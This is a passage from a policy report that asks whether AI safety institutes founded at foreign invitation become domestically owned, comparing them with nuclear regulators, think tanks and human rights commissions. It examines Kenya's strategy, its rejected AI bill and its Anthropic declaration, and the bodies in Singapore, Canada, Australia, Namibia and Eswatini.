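International support for new nuclear regulators is far more structured. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guides a state new to nuclear power through three milestones: readiness to commit to a nuclear programme, to invite bids for a plant, and to operate it. The agency expects the state to develop 19 areas along the way, including the regulatory framework. The IAEA contributes guidance, training and visits by foreign reviewers, while the state has to provide the law, the budget and the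 permanent staff. The reviewers come at the state's invitation, and the agency cannot enforce their recommendations.

Few newcomers to nuclear power have completed the sequence in recent decades, but the United Arab Emirates did. It created its regulator by law in 2009, hired experienced foreigners for senior posts and started its first reactor in 2020. Because money was not the constraint there, the UAE is a poor guide to what Kenya could afford.

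Vietnam's nuclear regulator outlived its original purpose. In 2016 parliament dropped the country's first planned nuclear plants, but the regulator carried on because hospitals and factories also use radioactive sources that need licensing. A nuclear regulator's survival is therefore weak evidence that it could supervise a reactor.

### The conditions that recur, and their exceptions

Christoplos and colleagues conclude that core funding was the most valuable thing the Think Tank Initiative provided. Institutes used it to hire and keep senior researchers, choose their own research questions and refuse menial roles in other people's projects. Project grants seldom pay for any of that. Core funding is still highly sought after, according to a survey of the sector by On Think Tanks (2025).

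The exceptions are the grantees that only survived, which had the same kind of money and were still struggling at the end. The evaluators found no sign that a period of core funding reliably makes an institute sustainable, and one grantee that had expanded on the grant said its "suit became too large". A lasting source of income that did not depend on the donor, such as an endowment, was a better predictor of security. For a government body, the equivalent is a line in the national budget.

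However, many of the Latin American and South Asian institutes thought that government funding would make their relationship with the government "too close for comfort". An AI evaluator that depends on the ministry of technology may be reluctant to publish a bad result about a system the ministry has bought. Human rights institutions face the same conflict more sharply. The Paris Principles address it with formal guarantees of independence, which are worth having on Linos and Pegram's evidence.

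Domestic users also help an institution survive, though they protect it much better from neglect than from a government that wants to be rid of it. People bring complaints to an ombudsman, companies report attacks to a response team, and a power company cannot run a reactor without the regulator's licence. These users keep an office busy, and some will protest if it closes. They did not protect institutions in Afghanistan and Niger, where new rulers had little to fear from complainants. Niger's commission was re-accredited with an A in October 2022 and was gone within two years.

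An institution may also last without much demand at home. Christoplos and colleagues note that demand for good research is sometimes low, and that a considerable number of the think tanks saw short-term research contracts as their best chance of some financial stability. Such contracts may keep an institute going, but its clients will largely decide what it studies. For AI groups, relying on contracts is perhaps the most likely way to survive without becoming domestically owned.

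Peer review seems to work when an institution stands to lose something from a bad result. Nepal's commission twice faced a recommended downgrade and kept its A status both times. Malaysia's commission, SUHAKAM, faced one in 2008 and announced in June 2026 that it had again kept its A status (SUHAKAM, 2026). In each case the committee gave the institution a warning and time to respond. GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2023) notes that Myanmar's commission challenged the committee's recommendation to remove its accreditation. The commission lost its status the following year.

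Between 2011 and 2017 the committee postponed its decision on Egypt's National Council for Human Rights seven times in a row, then renewed the council's A grade in 2018. In 2024 it recommended a downgrade, but a year later it let the council keep the grade. MENA Rights Group's *Civil society flags procedural and substantive flaws in SCA’s decision* (2026) reports that human rights organisations have formally objected. When a reviewer repeatedly warns an institution without acting on the warnings, the institution learns that it can wait.

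Peers may also protect one another. In 2025 the committee recommended downgrading India's commission to a B. Institutions from Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe supported India's challenge, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA's downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025), a joint statement by groups that favoured the downgrade. GANHRI's leadership rejected the challenge but sent the matter back to the committee. A year after the recommendation, the groups were still pressing for reform (Human Rights Watch, *GANHRI members should sustain pressure for reforms*, 2026).

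An institution can also leave the alliance, as Fiji's commission did when it resigned in April 2007, a month after being suspended. The country had no graded institution again until 2021, when a differently named commission received a B. Penalties work only on governments that value what they would lose, and governments with little concern for human rights are likely to value it least.

Early verdicts on these institutions are unreliable. Christoplos and colleagues judged ten years about right for an institute to transform itself, and thought nobody could have predicted at the start which institutes would survive without doing so. Nigeria's human rights commission was rated A in 2000, B in 2007 and A again in 2011, so an observer could have called it a success or a failure depending on the year.

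### Where the comparison with AI institutes breaks down

The largest difference between response teams and AI evaluators is their access to what they examine. A response team works on incidents in its own country, and the victims hand over evidence because they want help. An AI evaluator in a smaller state needs a model that a foreign company owns. It can pay for ordinary use or download a model that the developer has published, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. A new response team can earn trust at home through good work, but an evaluator that does the same still can't oblige a foreign company to open its systems.

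AI safety institutes also mostly lack the legal power of nuclear regulators. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence for a plant on its own territory, and the operator will lose money until the regulator is satisfied. The closest match to the reactor licence is probably government purchasing. If a health ministry is barred from buying an AI system until the institute has tested it, both the ministry and the seller need the institute. Such a rule would cover only the systems the state buys, which excludes most of the AI systems people have on their phones.

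The network of AI institutes also has no published grades and no privilege comparable to speaking rights that a member can lose. Adding them would be difficult with only ten members, because each would be reviewing close partners, and the two with the most model access could hardly be neutral about the rest. GANHRI can draw reviewers from more than a hundred institutions and still faces accusations of leniency.

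Even strict reviews would have to be more frequent than in the human rights model, where an institution with an A rating typically waits about five years between full reviews. A well-run ombudsman's office can do useful work for most of that time with the same law and similar methods, but an AI evaluator cannot. Its tests become too easy as models improve, and a five-person unit may lose its only specialist to a company between reviews.

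## Kenya: what the official record shows

Kenya apparently had no institute of its own when it joined the network. Philip Thigo, the President's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country at the members' first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Mabonga's report on the meeting for the state news agency, described Kenya as the only African nation in the network but mentioned no Kenyan institute.

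Two years later, it is still hard to tell whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. If a working one has developed there, an invitation may be enough to start an institute in a country with little money for it.

### Whether the institute exists

In March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting, Kenya's ministry for information and communications published the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Its table of governance projects includes "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". So the ministry was still planning an institute after Kenya had joined a network of such institutes and while Kenyans were taking part in one of the network's joint tests.

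By November 2026, Adan and colleagues were writing about Kenya's institute as an established body. They argued that standing evaluation work in Africa would need dedicated computing power, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years to assess AI systems used on the continent. In their view, Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, not the computing power. They cite no source for the team or the mandate. They also count Kenya's two joint tests among twelve African projects that all ran on time-limited resources. A permanent team can work on a project with borrowed access, so this is compatible with their claim about the team and the mandate but does not support it.

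Adan and colleagues may still have based the claim on a Kenyan participant's description of the team, though readers cannot verify this. They talked informally with participants in several of the projects to check their reading of the documents, but did not use these conversations as data.

The reports on the joint tests do not establish whether Kenya has an AI safety institute either. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the participants as "AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) and government mandated offices" from a list of countries that includes Kenya, but does not indicate which countries have which. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) uses much the same wording for a later test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its table of test data credits one dataset to "France AISI" and calls another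 the Kenya-contributed dataset, though this difference may be only a drafting habit.

Angela Kinuthia, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie and Jean Wangari are listed as contributors to both reports. Neither list gives affiliations, but both group people roughly by country, and these four come between the Japanese and the Korean names. Adan and colleagues also count four Kenyan authors on each report. The exercises took place in February and July 2025, and the return of the same people is the best public sign of a stable team. The lists do not show who employs them, and they could be civil servants, university staff or consultants.

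Five things would normally confirm that a public body exists:

- *Legal instrument:* not found. The strategy's entry is a plan and creates nothing.
- *Host body:* not found. The strategy's governance table assigns the institute to no ministry, agency or university, and the joint reports do not name one.
- *Budget line:* not found. Adan and colleagues give no figure for the institute and no source of money.
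- *Named staff:* partly found. Four people contributed to both reports, but their employer and posts are unknown.
- *Published work:* found, though only inside reports that other institutes led. It consists mainly of Kiswahili analyses and ten test tasks on fraud.

"Not found" is only weak evidence of absence here, because a notice in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, or a line in a ministry's budget could exist without any of these authors mentioning it.

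Kenya most likely has a small team with some official backing, which its partners call an institute because that is the network's usual word for a member's technical body. The government might instead have quietly founded an institute after March 2025, but there would probably be more evidence of a formal institute by autumn 2026, when several other offices were speaking for Kenya on AI safety.

### What the strategy planned

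Foreign agencies helped with Kenya's AI strategy. In the acknowledgements, John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, thanks Germany's development ministry, the European Union, Canada's IDRC and the British foreign office for their support. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international organisation, led the town halls, focus groups and interviews. A Kenyan working group and steering committee also took part, and foreign help with the consultation doesn't mean that foreigners set the goals. An overseas safety agency is unlikely to have chosen the main goal, which is to turn Kenya into Africa's leading centre for developing AI models.

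The safety institute has a minor place in the plan. It is the last of three projects meant to produce "risk and safety frameworks", after local safety standards and a system of audits to apply them. The ministry will judge all three by the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted, so it could meet its target without opening an institute. The executive summary's examples of key milestones are a national AI policy, research and innovation hubs, pilot projects and a system for monitoring progress, and do not include the institute.

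The ministry was more specific about other plans. It placed a task force on AI threats within a proposed national cybersecurity centre, and another AI task force within the coordination committee of a proposed data governance office. It also set a target of two joint infrastructure projects with companies in five years. The governance table lists no host or date for the institute. This is close to what Meyer and colleagues describe, in which a government plans an organisation it cannot yet build. However, the strategy runs until 2030, so a project that has not started by the end of 2026 may still go ahead.

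The ministry also said that Kenya should first adopt a national policy on AI and emerging technologies that aligns with the strategy, then a "soft" regulatory framework, and an act of parliament only as AI matures in the country.

### The slow policy and the rejected bill

Eighteen months after the strategy, Kenya's AI policy was still a draft. Kimaiyo (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, that the draft had reached the validation stage. Emmanuel Kata, head of the government's ICT Security Directorate, said the principal secretary and the cabinet secretary had to approve it before the public could comment.

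Kata was speaking at Daystar University, where researchers presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to officials and academics. Kata represented the Kenyan government, and the British High Commissioner stressed Kenya's partnership with the United Kingdom on AI safety. A national safety institute might be expected to attend a meeting on the science of AI risk, but none appears in Kimaiyo's newspaper report. This suggests that the ministry's own security officials, rather than an institute, speak publicly for the government on AI safety within Kenya, though one newspaper report cannot prove that nobody from the team attended.

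The university's vice-chancellor, Laban Ayiro, urged the government to bring private universities into AI research, arguing that they already had the infrastructure and expertise. Ayiro has an obvious interest in making this claim, but if it is even partly right, Kenya could staff an evaluation unit from its own universities and still lacks an arrangement between them and the state.

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, Kenya's first bill specifically on AI. It would have created three bodies. An AI Commissioner would register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. An AI Authority would set industry standards and run sandboxes, in which start-ups try out products under supervision. An Advisory Committee would warn the government about new risks. Penalties included fines of up to five million shillings or a share of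 annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government as building its AI policy through a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law.

None of these was an AI safety institute, and the commissioner would have had powers that such institutes normally lack. But the bill could have given Kenya's evaluators a domestic client, which they do not seem to have, because a commissioner required to audit AI systems would need people who can test them. Mandatory audits might have made an evaluation team as indispensable as a nuclear regulator.

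The Senate's committee on information and communications technology rejected the bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 16 October 2026) reports that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi found the worry reasonable, because most Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little capital. The rejection leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI law, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 fills only part of the gap.

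Seven weeks later, on 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had advised the full Senate not to proceed with the bill, arguing that legislation should wait for a national policy. The two articles probably describe the same decision at different stages. The recommendation does not bind the Senate, so the bill is not formally dead.

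This was only partly a defeat for AI safety in Kenya. Nyamu's bill tried to legislate for some of what the ministry had planned, including audits and sandboxes, before the policy was ready. By asking for the policy first, the committee returned to the order in the strategy. As a result, the policy is now the institute's best chance of a formal mandate. If the final text names the institute, gives it a host and assigns it a task, the institute will be more secure than it is now, although a later minister could change a policy far more easily than a statute.

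### The Special Envoy and the agreements abroad

Progress abroad has been faster, and most of it has involved one person, Thigo, whose international standing predates the network. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* notes that he has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on AI since 2023. That may help explain why the network's organisers thought of Kenya, although no published account describes how they chose it.

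In September 2026, Thigo's work led to two announcements within a week. The first was an African AI safety initiative focused particularly on protecting children. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), published on 17 September, traces the initiative's momentum to a session between President William Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron at a summit in Nairobi. Thigo said Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration.

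So far the initiative is a text under discussion, and that report mentions no organisation, budget or date for it. Capital FM names France, Australia and the United kingdom as partners, which is surprising for an African project because all three are members of the network from outside the continent. Other African governments may well be involved, but the ministry did not mention any. Child safety is a plausible priority for a country with a young population, but the subject came up in talks between two presidents, so it is difficult to know which side chose it.

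The second announcement was an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*, Thigo had earlier met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elizabeth Kelly, who leads its Beneficial Deployments team. Kelly was previously the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which convened the network's launch. The 2024 invitation therefore put Kenya in touch with institutions and with people, some of whom later moved to the companies.

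Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) lists its subjects as skills, research, public-sector applications, AI safety and evaluation, and AI in education and health. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed for Kenya and Kelly signed for the company. Thigo was one of two witnesses. The declaration is an umbrella agreement under which ministries and agencies can work out their own programmes. Kenyan law will govern any use of government data.

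The declaration will matter to Kenyan evaluators mostly if it brings access to models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the joint tests, and a developer could quickly change that by granting access. But the company being tested decides whether that access continues. Under Anthropic's existing programme, outside researchers must submit a new application for each project. Kenya may have negotiated better terms, but an umbrella agreement leaves such terms to later documents.

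The agreement could also create a conflict of interest. If Kenyan schools and clinics come to rely on Anthropic's models, the government may be less willing to publish bad test results about them. The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation, along with other relevant institutions. This does little to reduce the conflict, since the two named bodies are not technical and an independent evaluator would be better placed to keep testing separate from deployment.

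Kenya has a practical reason to want a relationship with Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that the signing came days after the company had named Kenya in a threat report. Such reports describe misuse of an AI developer's own models. The developer can observe this misuse in its systems, but a government can usually learn about it only from victims or from the company.

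### Deliberate positioning or dependence on one office

On a favourable reading, Kenya is doing roughly what it set out to do. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* lists an AI diplomacy programme among its projects, and the ministry proposed to measure success partly by the number of useful partnerships on AI governance. A country that cannot make developers open their models can still help those who have access, and a seat in the network costs far less than an institute on the British scale. Kenya's role also grew between the two 2025 tests, from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud. People in Kenya might recognise fraud as a risk, and testing for it is closer to the concerns about misuse in the strategy than testing for biological weapons would be.

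One reason to doubt that the institute will take root is that so much of Kenya's involvement has relied on one person. Thigo spoke for Kenya at the launch, led the talks with Anthropic, witnessed the declaration and announced the African initiative. He serves as special envoy to the president who appointed him, and a later president could leave the post empty or appoint someone with other interests. No known law requires any ministry to keep Kenya in the network. Domestic responsibility is also divided. The ICT ministry is responsible for the strategy and the policy, while the Prime Cabinet Secretary's office and the foreign ministry are responsible for the Anthropic agreement. None of them has publicly taken charge of the institute.

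These readings are partly compatible, because a government can seek influence abroad deliberately and still let most of it depend on one official. The strategy's diplomacy programme is good evidence of intent that the sceptics cannot easily dismiss, but they have the stronger case about what would remain if Thigo left. The Anthropic declaration reduces the dependence on him slightly, since a permanent ministry signed it and has to help coordinate it. If he left, the coordinators would still have an agreement with a company, but that agreement alone would not give them a team that can test models.

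Kenya seems to have a small technical team that does not yet have an institution around it. The outward form of an institution is almost missing, as the public record shows no statute or host, but four people did work that anyone can inspect. The case therefore fits poorly with isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of an institution without doing its work. Such a team could disappear without any formal decision to close it.

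It is harder to judge whether the fraud tasks were a first step in adapting the institute to Kenyan needs. On Acharya's account of localization, a sign of this would be that the testing had become attached to an existing Kenyan practice, such as fraud prevention at banks or the work of the data protection commissioner. No published document links the tasks to either. The joint exercise had already chosen fraud as one of its subjects, so Kenya may have been responding to its partners' request as much as raising its own concern.

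### Kenya on the six markers

| Marker | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Not shown | The strategy plans an institute, and no known law, decree or policy names one |
| Budget line | Unknown | No figure has appeared, and the money may sit inside a ministry's general budget |
| Permanent staff | Unconfirmed | Adan and colleagues report a permanent team without a source; four contributors recur |
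| Agenda of its own | Partly met | Kenyans wrote tasks on fraud, but for an exercise that others designed |
| Output without the seeder | Not shown | All the published work appears in joint reports |
| Survival | Too early | Kenya has had no change of president since it joined |

The evidence supports at most partial Kenyan control of the institute's agenda, so nobody can yet call the institute domestically owned by these criteria. It is not yet clear whether the institute will last, although Kenya stayed in the network after the US administration and its policy changed.

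The scores could be too low. Adan and colleagues warn that joint reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than the participants', and that an institute may have played a role the record doesn't mention. Kenya's team may also have tested systems for a ministry, or advised a bank on fraud, without publishing anything. Evaluators often have good reason to keep such work confidential, since a report on how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards would also help criminals.

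Skills can also build up outside any official body. In 2025 researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan company, published a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical AI. They objected that it relied on doctors' opinions over stronger evidence, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical conditions. The critique shows that people in Kenya can find faults in a leading developer's test, which is part of what a safety institute needs, but the researchers ran no models, so it does not show that Kenya could carry out a frontier evaluation. The four contributors to the joint exercises may also have passed on what they learned through teaching or a new job, and no official document would record it.

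Official sources can also overstate what still exists. Governments announce declarations on the day they sign them but seldom announce that a small team has stopped meeting. The two exercises in which the four Kenyans appear date from 2025, so the reports on them don't show where those people work at the end of 2026.

Interviews with the contributors would probably answer most of these questions within a week. Without interviews, the text of the national policy will show whether the government wants the institute enough to give it an official home, and the next budget may show whether the government will fund it. Kenya's general election is due in August 2027. Kenya's seat in the network would have outlasted the person who first held it if a new president appointed no technology envoy and Kenyan evaluators still took part in the network's next test from an identifiable office.

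## Government bodies in Singapore, Australia, Canada and newer entrants

Kenya's missing budget and unplaced team could be signs of a weak institute or normal for a young one. Five other governments without a frontier lab have a roughly similar body, and their records offer some evidence of which explanation is right.

| Marker | Singapore | Canada | Australia | Namibia | Eswatini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
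| Founding decision | Designation in May 2024 | Funding in April 2024, opening in November | Announcement in late 2025 | Opening in September 2026 | Launch in October 2026 |
| Host | University research centre, under a digital agency | Industry department | Industry department | National research commission | National standards authority |
| Known budget | S$50 million for the whole centre | C$50 million | A$29.9 million | Unknown | Unknown |
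| Staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal basis | Formal designation by the agency | Budget decision | National AI Plan | 2004 act, for the host only | 2003 act, for the host only |
| Publications | Reports, tools and joint studies | Joint study with Singapore | Account of its part in a joint test | None known | None known |
| Late 2026 | Active | Network member | Network member | Ten weeks old | Laboratory only proposed |

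Entries marked "unknown", particularly in the staff row, are gaps in the evidence, not zeros. Singapore, Canada and Australia certainly have people doing this work.

### Singapore's centre came before the network

Singapore began funding this kind of work before any country had an AI safety institute. In July 2021 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital agency, and the National Research Foundation committed S$50 million over five years to "digital trust", according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). In June 2022 the minister Josephine Teo launched a Digital Trust Centre to lead the research, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022).

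The centre is at Nanyang Technological University. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* dates the centre's grant from 1 October 2022. A government could want all of the centre's work without worrying about frontier AI. The centre funds university research on trust technologies, helps companies turn the results into products, offers businesses a sandbox for solving data-sharing problems, and aims to train 100 researchers.

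IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). That was the day after governments adopted the Seoul statement. The timing strongly suggests that the summit prompted the announcement, although the centre had already been running for almost two years.

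Of the institute's two parent bodies, IMDA sets baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes, while the centre leads the technical work. IMDA is a statutory board, a public agency with its own act of parliament. The institute's only legal basis is IMDA's designation, but that is a formal mandate that names the body, so Singapore meets the marker.

The grant averages S$10 million (about US$7.4 million) a year over five years. That is a little below Allen and Adamson's figure for a typical institute, and it also has to cover the centre's work on data sharing. If the five years run from October 2022, the funding ends in September 2027. Singapore can easily afford to replace it. *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government had set aside S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, but the institute has no guaranteed share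 of this general research fund.

### Singapore's testing tools and who uses them

Singapore also had its own testing software. AI Verify, which IMDA was promoting by June 2022, is a framework and toolkit for checking AI systems against principles of good governance. Project Moonshot is a later, open-source tool for testing large language models. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Works* describes adding features to both tools for the institute's safety tests.

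The transplant effect suggests checking whether these tools have domestic users, and they do. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, reports that the AI Verify Foundation, which involves companies and open-source developers in the work, has more than 250 corporate members worldwide. The foundation runs a scheme in which independent firms test AI applications for the companies that deploy them. By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 real applications in 14 sectors. The government has also built two safety tools for its own agencies, Litmus to test systems before release and Sentinel to restrict what they do in use.

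Thirty applications is a modest number for a rich city-state, and foundation membership requires little of a company. Still, no other smaller state in the network has a comparable record of testing for domestic users.

It is less clear how much of this work belongs to the institute. The strategy update's chapter on trust in AI covers AI Verify, Moonshot and the testing scheme but does not mention the institute. The chapter on foreign relations mentions AI safety institutes as bodies with which Singapore cooperates. The name "AI Safety Institute" may therefore be mainly a way for Singapore to present existing work to foreign counterparts.

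The centre's research supports this reading. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists six projects at two universities and A*STAR, the national science agency, each with a note on its relevance to the institute. One project is about verifying a computation when some participants are malicious, and its note is "Enhance LLM". Existing projects seem to have been grouped under a new heading. That is an easy way to found an institute, but it differs from isomorphic mimicry because real research was under way before the relabelling.

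The institute has also produced work that the 2021 plans could not have included. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a list of research problems that scientists drew up at a meeting in Singapore a year earlier, and has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) covers an exercise in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. Participants found that the applications' security was inconsistent and their protections in several languages were inadequate. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly tested whether AI agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking data. Singapore's institute also studies emotional dependence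 on AI and the habit of leaving one's thinking to AI, topics that are unusual for an institute on the British model.

### Whether outsiders seeded Singapore's institute

Outsiders did not seed the centre under the definition used here, because two domestic agencies paid for it and decided to do so before either the British model or the network existed. Outsiders did supply the name, a group of peer institutes and probably some of the interest in frontier models. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes the institute as in talks with its American and British counterparts and "actively seeking collaboration" on research, good practice and training. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* reports a later agreement with the United Kingdom covering safety research, international standards, knowledge exchange and testing frameworks. Neither document mentions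 foreign money for the institute.

Foreign groups did support one event, the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which the government organised in May 2026. The supporters were the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit; the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers; and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Over 100 people from 12 countries attended. The support may have been money, speakers or both, but outside support for a conference doesn't make the host institute dependent on its sponsors.

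Singapore has started helping other countries. Its partners in the red teaming challenge included public bodies in Brunei, Cambodia and Indonesia, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). The government plans to use its 2027 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to move from frameworks to "practical capability transfer". If Singaporeans taught a Cambodian cybersecurity agency to test chatbots, that agency would be externally seeded without the involvement of a frontier power.

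Singapore pays for its institute, has given it a mandate and largely chooses its work, so it meets all three conditions for domestic ownership. The institute's survival hasn't yet been seriously tested, because the same party has governed since 1959 and the original grant is still running. Singapore's programme also came before the invitation, so its success is little evidence of what an invitation can achieve in a country that has no such programme.

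### Canada built an institute and Australia followed later

Canada's government put money into an institute in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and opened it on 12 November, eight days before the network first met. The institute is part of the federal industry department and has C$50 million over five years, some of which pays for research through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, and the National Research Council. Foreign governments supplied the idea of such an institute but none of the money, so it was externally seeded only in the weakest sense.

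Canada has changed prime ministers since then, though Mark Carney and Justin Trudeau, whom he replaced in March 2025, are both Liberals. The institute kept its place in the network. Singapore's institute also lists a completed joint study with Canada's, which examined whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. One study with a foreign partner is limited evidence of an independent programme, but the subject makes sense for a bilingual country.

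The size of the Canadian team is an important unknown. An institute that passes most of its money to university researchers can produce good papers with very few civil servants. However, it may struggle to test a new model at short notice, because professors have their own schedules and are not obliged to change them. But research groups paid from several sources would probably keep working if the institute closed.

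Australia also signed the Seoul statement but had no institute when it attended the network's launch. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on five organisations for expertise when it took part in the network's joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The five were Data61, the data research arm of the national science agency CSIRO; an AI institute at the University of New South Wales; and three private groups, Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

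This arrangement shows that a country can contribute to technical work without an institute if it has capable researchers and an official who knows whom to contact. The arrangement is also fragile, because evaluation for the network was not the main job of any of the five. Kenya might have done something similar with its universities and technology companies, but nobody has published an account of whom it relied on.

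Australia then announced an institute in November 2025, about a year after joining, with A$29.9 million in funding, and included it in the National AI Plan that December. Crypto News Navigator's *Singapore commits over 778 million to AI research over next six years* mentions the decision in passing. The institute is part of the industry department, which is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Officials expected it to test advanced models and advise the regulators that already enforce consumer, privacy and safety law. Those regulators could give the institute the kind of domestic client that Kenya's evaluators seem to lack.

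Australia is the clearest case of a country being invited to join the network of AI safety institutes before it had one. The invitation may have helped, since a government that regularly attends the network's meetings is likely to want its own institute eventually. But Australian researchers and campaigners had also been asking for an institute, and the government had been consulting on AI rules since 2023. The network probably made it easier for the government to agree to their request.

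The Australian and Canadian institutes are both well ahead of Kenya's in funding and in having an official home, but their public records are weaker on what the money has bought. When the department updated its account of the language test in June 2026, it credited the outside researchers but described no permanent evaluation staff. That omission would be natural in a page about work done before the institute existed, so it is poor evidence that the institute has no staff.

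### Namibia's institute answers a domestic request

Namibia's state research commission launched a national AI institute on 23 September 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). The institute is a borderline case here because safety is only part of its job.

Namibians were the first to ask for an AI institute in their country. *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a national task force on new technologies recommended one in 2022. The task force wanted it to oversee AI projects, encourage the use of AI, support new ventures, and recruit and train experts, but did not list safety among its purposes.

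The commission and UNESCO then assessed the country's readiness for AI, with support from the Japanese government, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Their report called for a "national responsible AI institute", as quoted in van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. So foreign help may have added the word "responsible" to an idea Namibians already had. The Namibian's commentary *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report* complained that the assessment offered little new and that an institute had been on the country's to-do list for three or four years.

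Japan supported the assessment, but no funder of the institute itself has come to light. Namibian organisations sometimes pay for AI work. For instance, the central bank funded an AI and robotics accelerator at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, which supports the country's first bachelor's degree in AI. The commission also receives foreign money, including UNESCO funds for bringing coding and AI into schools.

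The institute has a more secure host than most of the other new bodies, because the commission has had a legal basis since 2004. The commission also regulates biosafety and biotechnology, so its staff have some experience of judging technical risks. Peters and colleagues all work at the commission and have an interest in presenting it well, but its legal basis does not depend on their account.

Even so, the institute is unlikely to test many models soon. According to Peters and colleagues, the readiness report found gaps in regulation, data, expertise, infrastructure and public awareness. Early in 2026 the country had neither a national AI strategy nor a comprehensive data protection law. A team that has to help with all of this will probably spend most of its time on training and coordination. Informanté, a Namibian newspaper, described plans for the institute to coordinate research, encourage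 innovation and give guidance on ethics, a role closer to that of a research council than an evaluation unit.

### Eswatini's centre starts with its host's own software

Eswatini's body has safety in its name but approaches it less directly. The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, an outside partner, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the authority provides leadership and knowledge of standards, while AICE Africa provides expertise in AI governance, technical work and training.

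The centre's first task is to modernise the authority itself. The partners are developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that will handle information on standards, certification, inspections and management. Professional training and services for industry come later. A laboratory to test AI systems with African languages and data is still a proposal. The partners say certification will have to wait for validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

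That order is sensible, because an office that certified AI systems before it had a reliable test would do harm. It also avoids what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. But it means the centre's first product will be an AI system for its own host, and AICE Africa, given its technical role, will probably help to build it. One of the centre's founders would then also be a supplier, which would be an awkward start for an independent judge of AI.

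The standards authority is well established. Eswatini created it by a 2003 act, and it answers to the commerce ministry and a ten-member council, according to the International Trade Administration's *Eswatini Country Commercial Guide*. Its executive director, Ncamiso Mhlanga, argues that standards bodies must be able to assess AI as businesses and public services come to rely on it. John Kamara, who heads AICE Africa, wants Africa to depend less on foreign evaluators. It is unclear which of the two proposed the centre, and neither has named a funder or a budget.

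Standards bodies already inspect and certify products, companies are used to dealing with them, and certification can bring in fees. An institute created at a summit lacks these advantages. The partners plan a regional summit in July 2027, and by then it should be clear whether they have a laboratory.

### South Asia has more declarations than institutions

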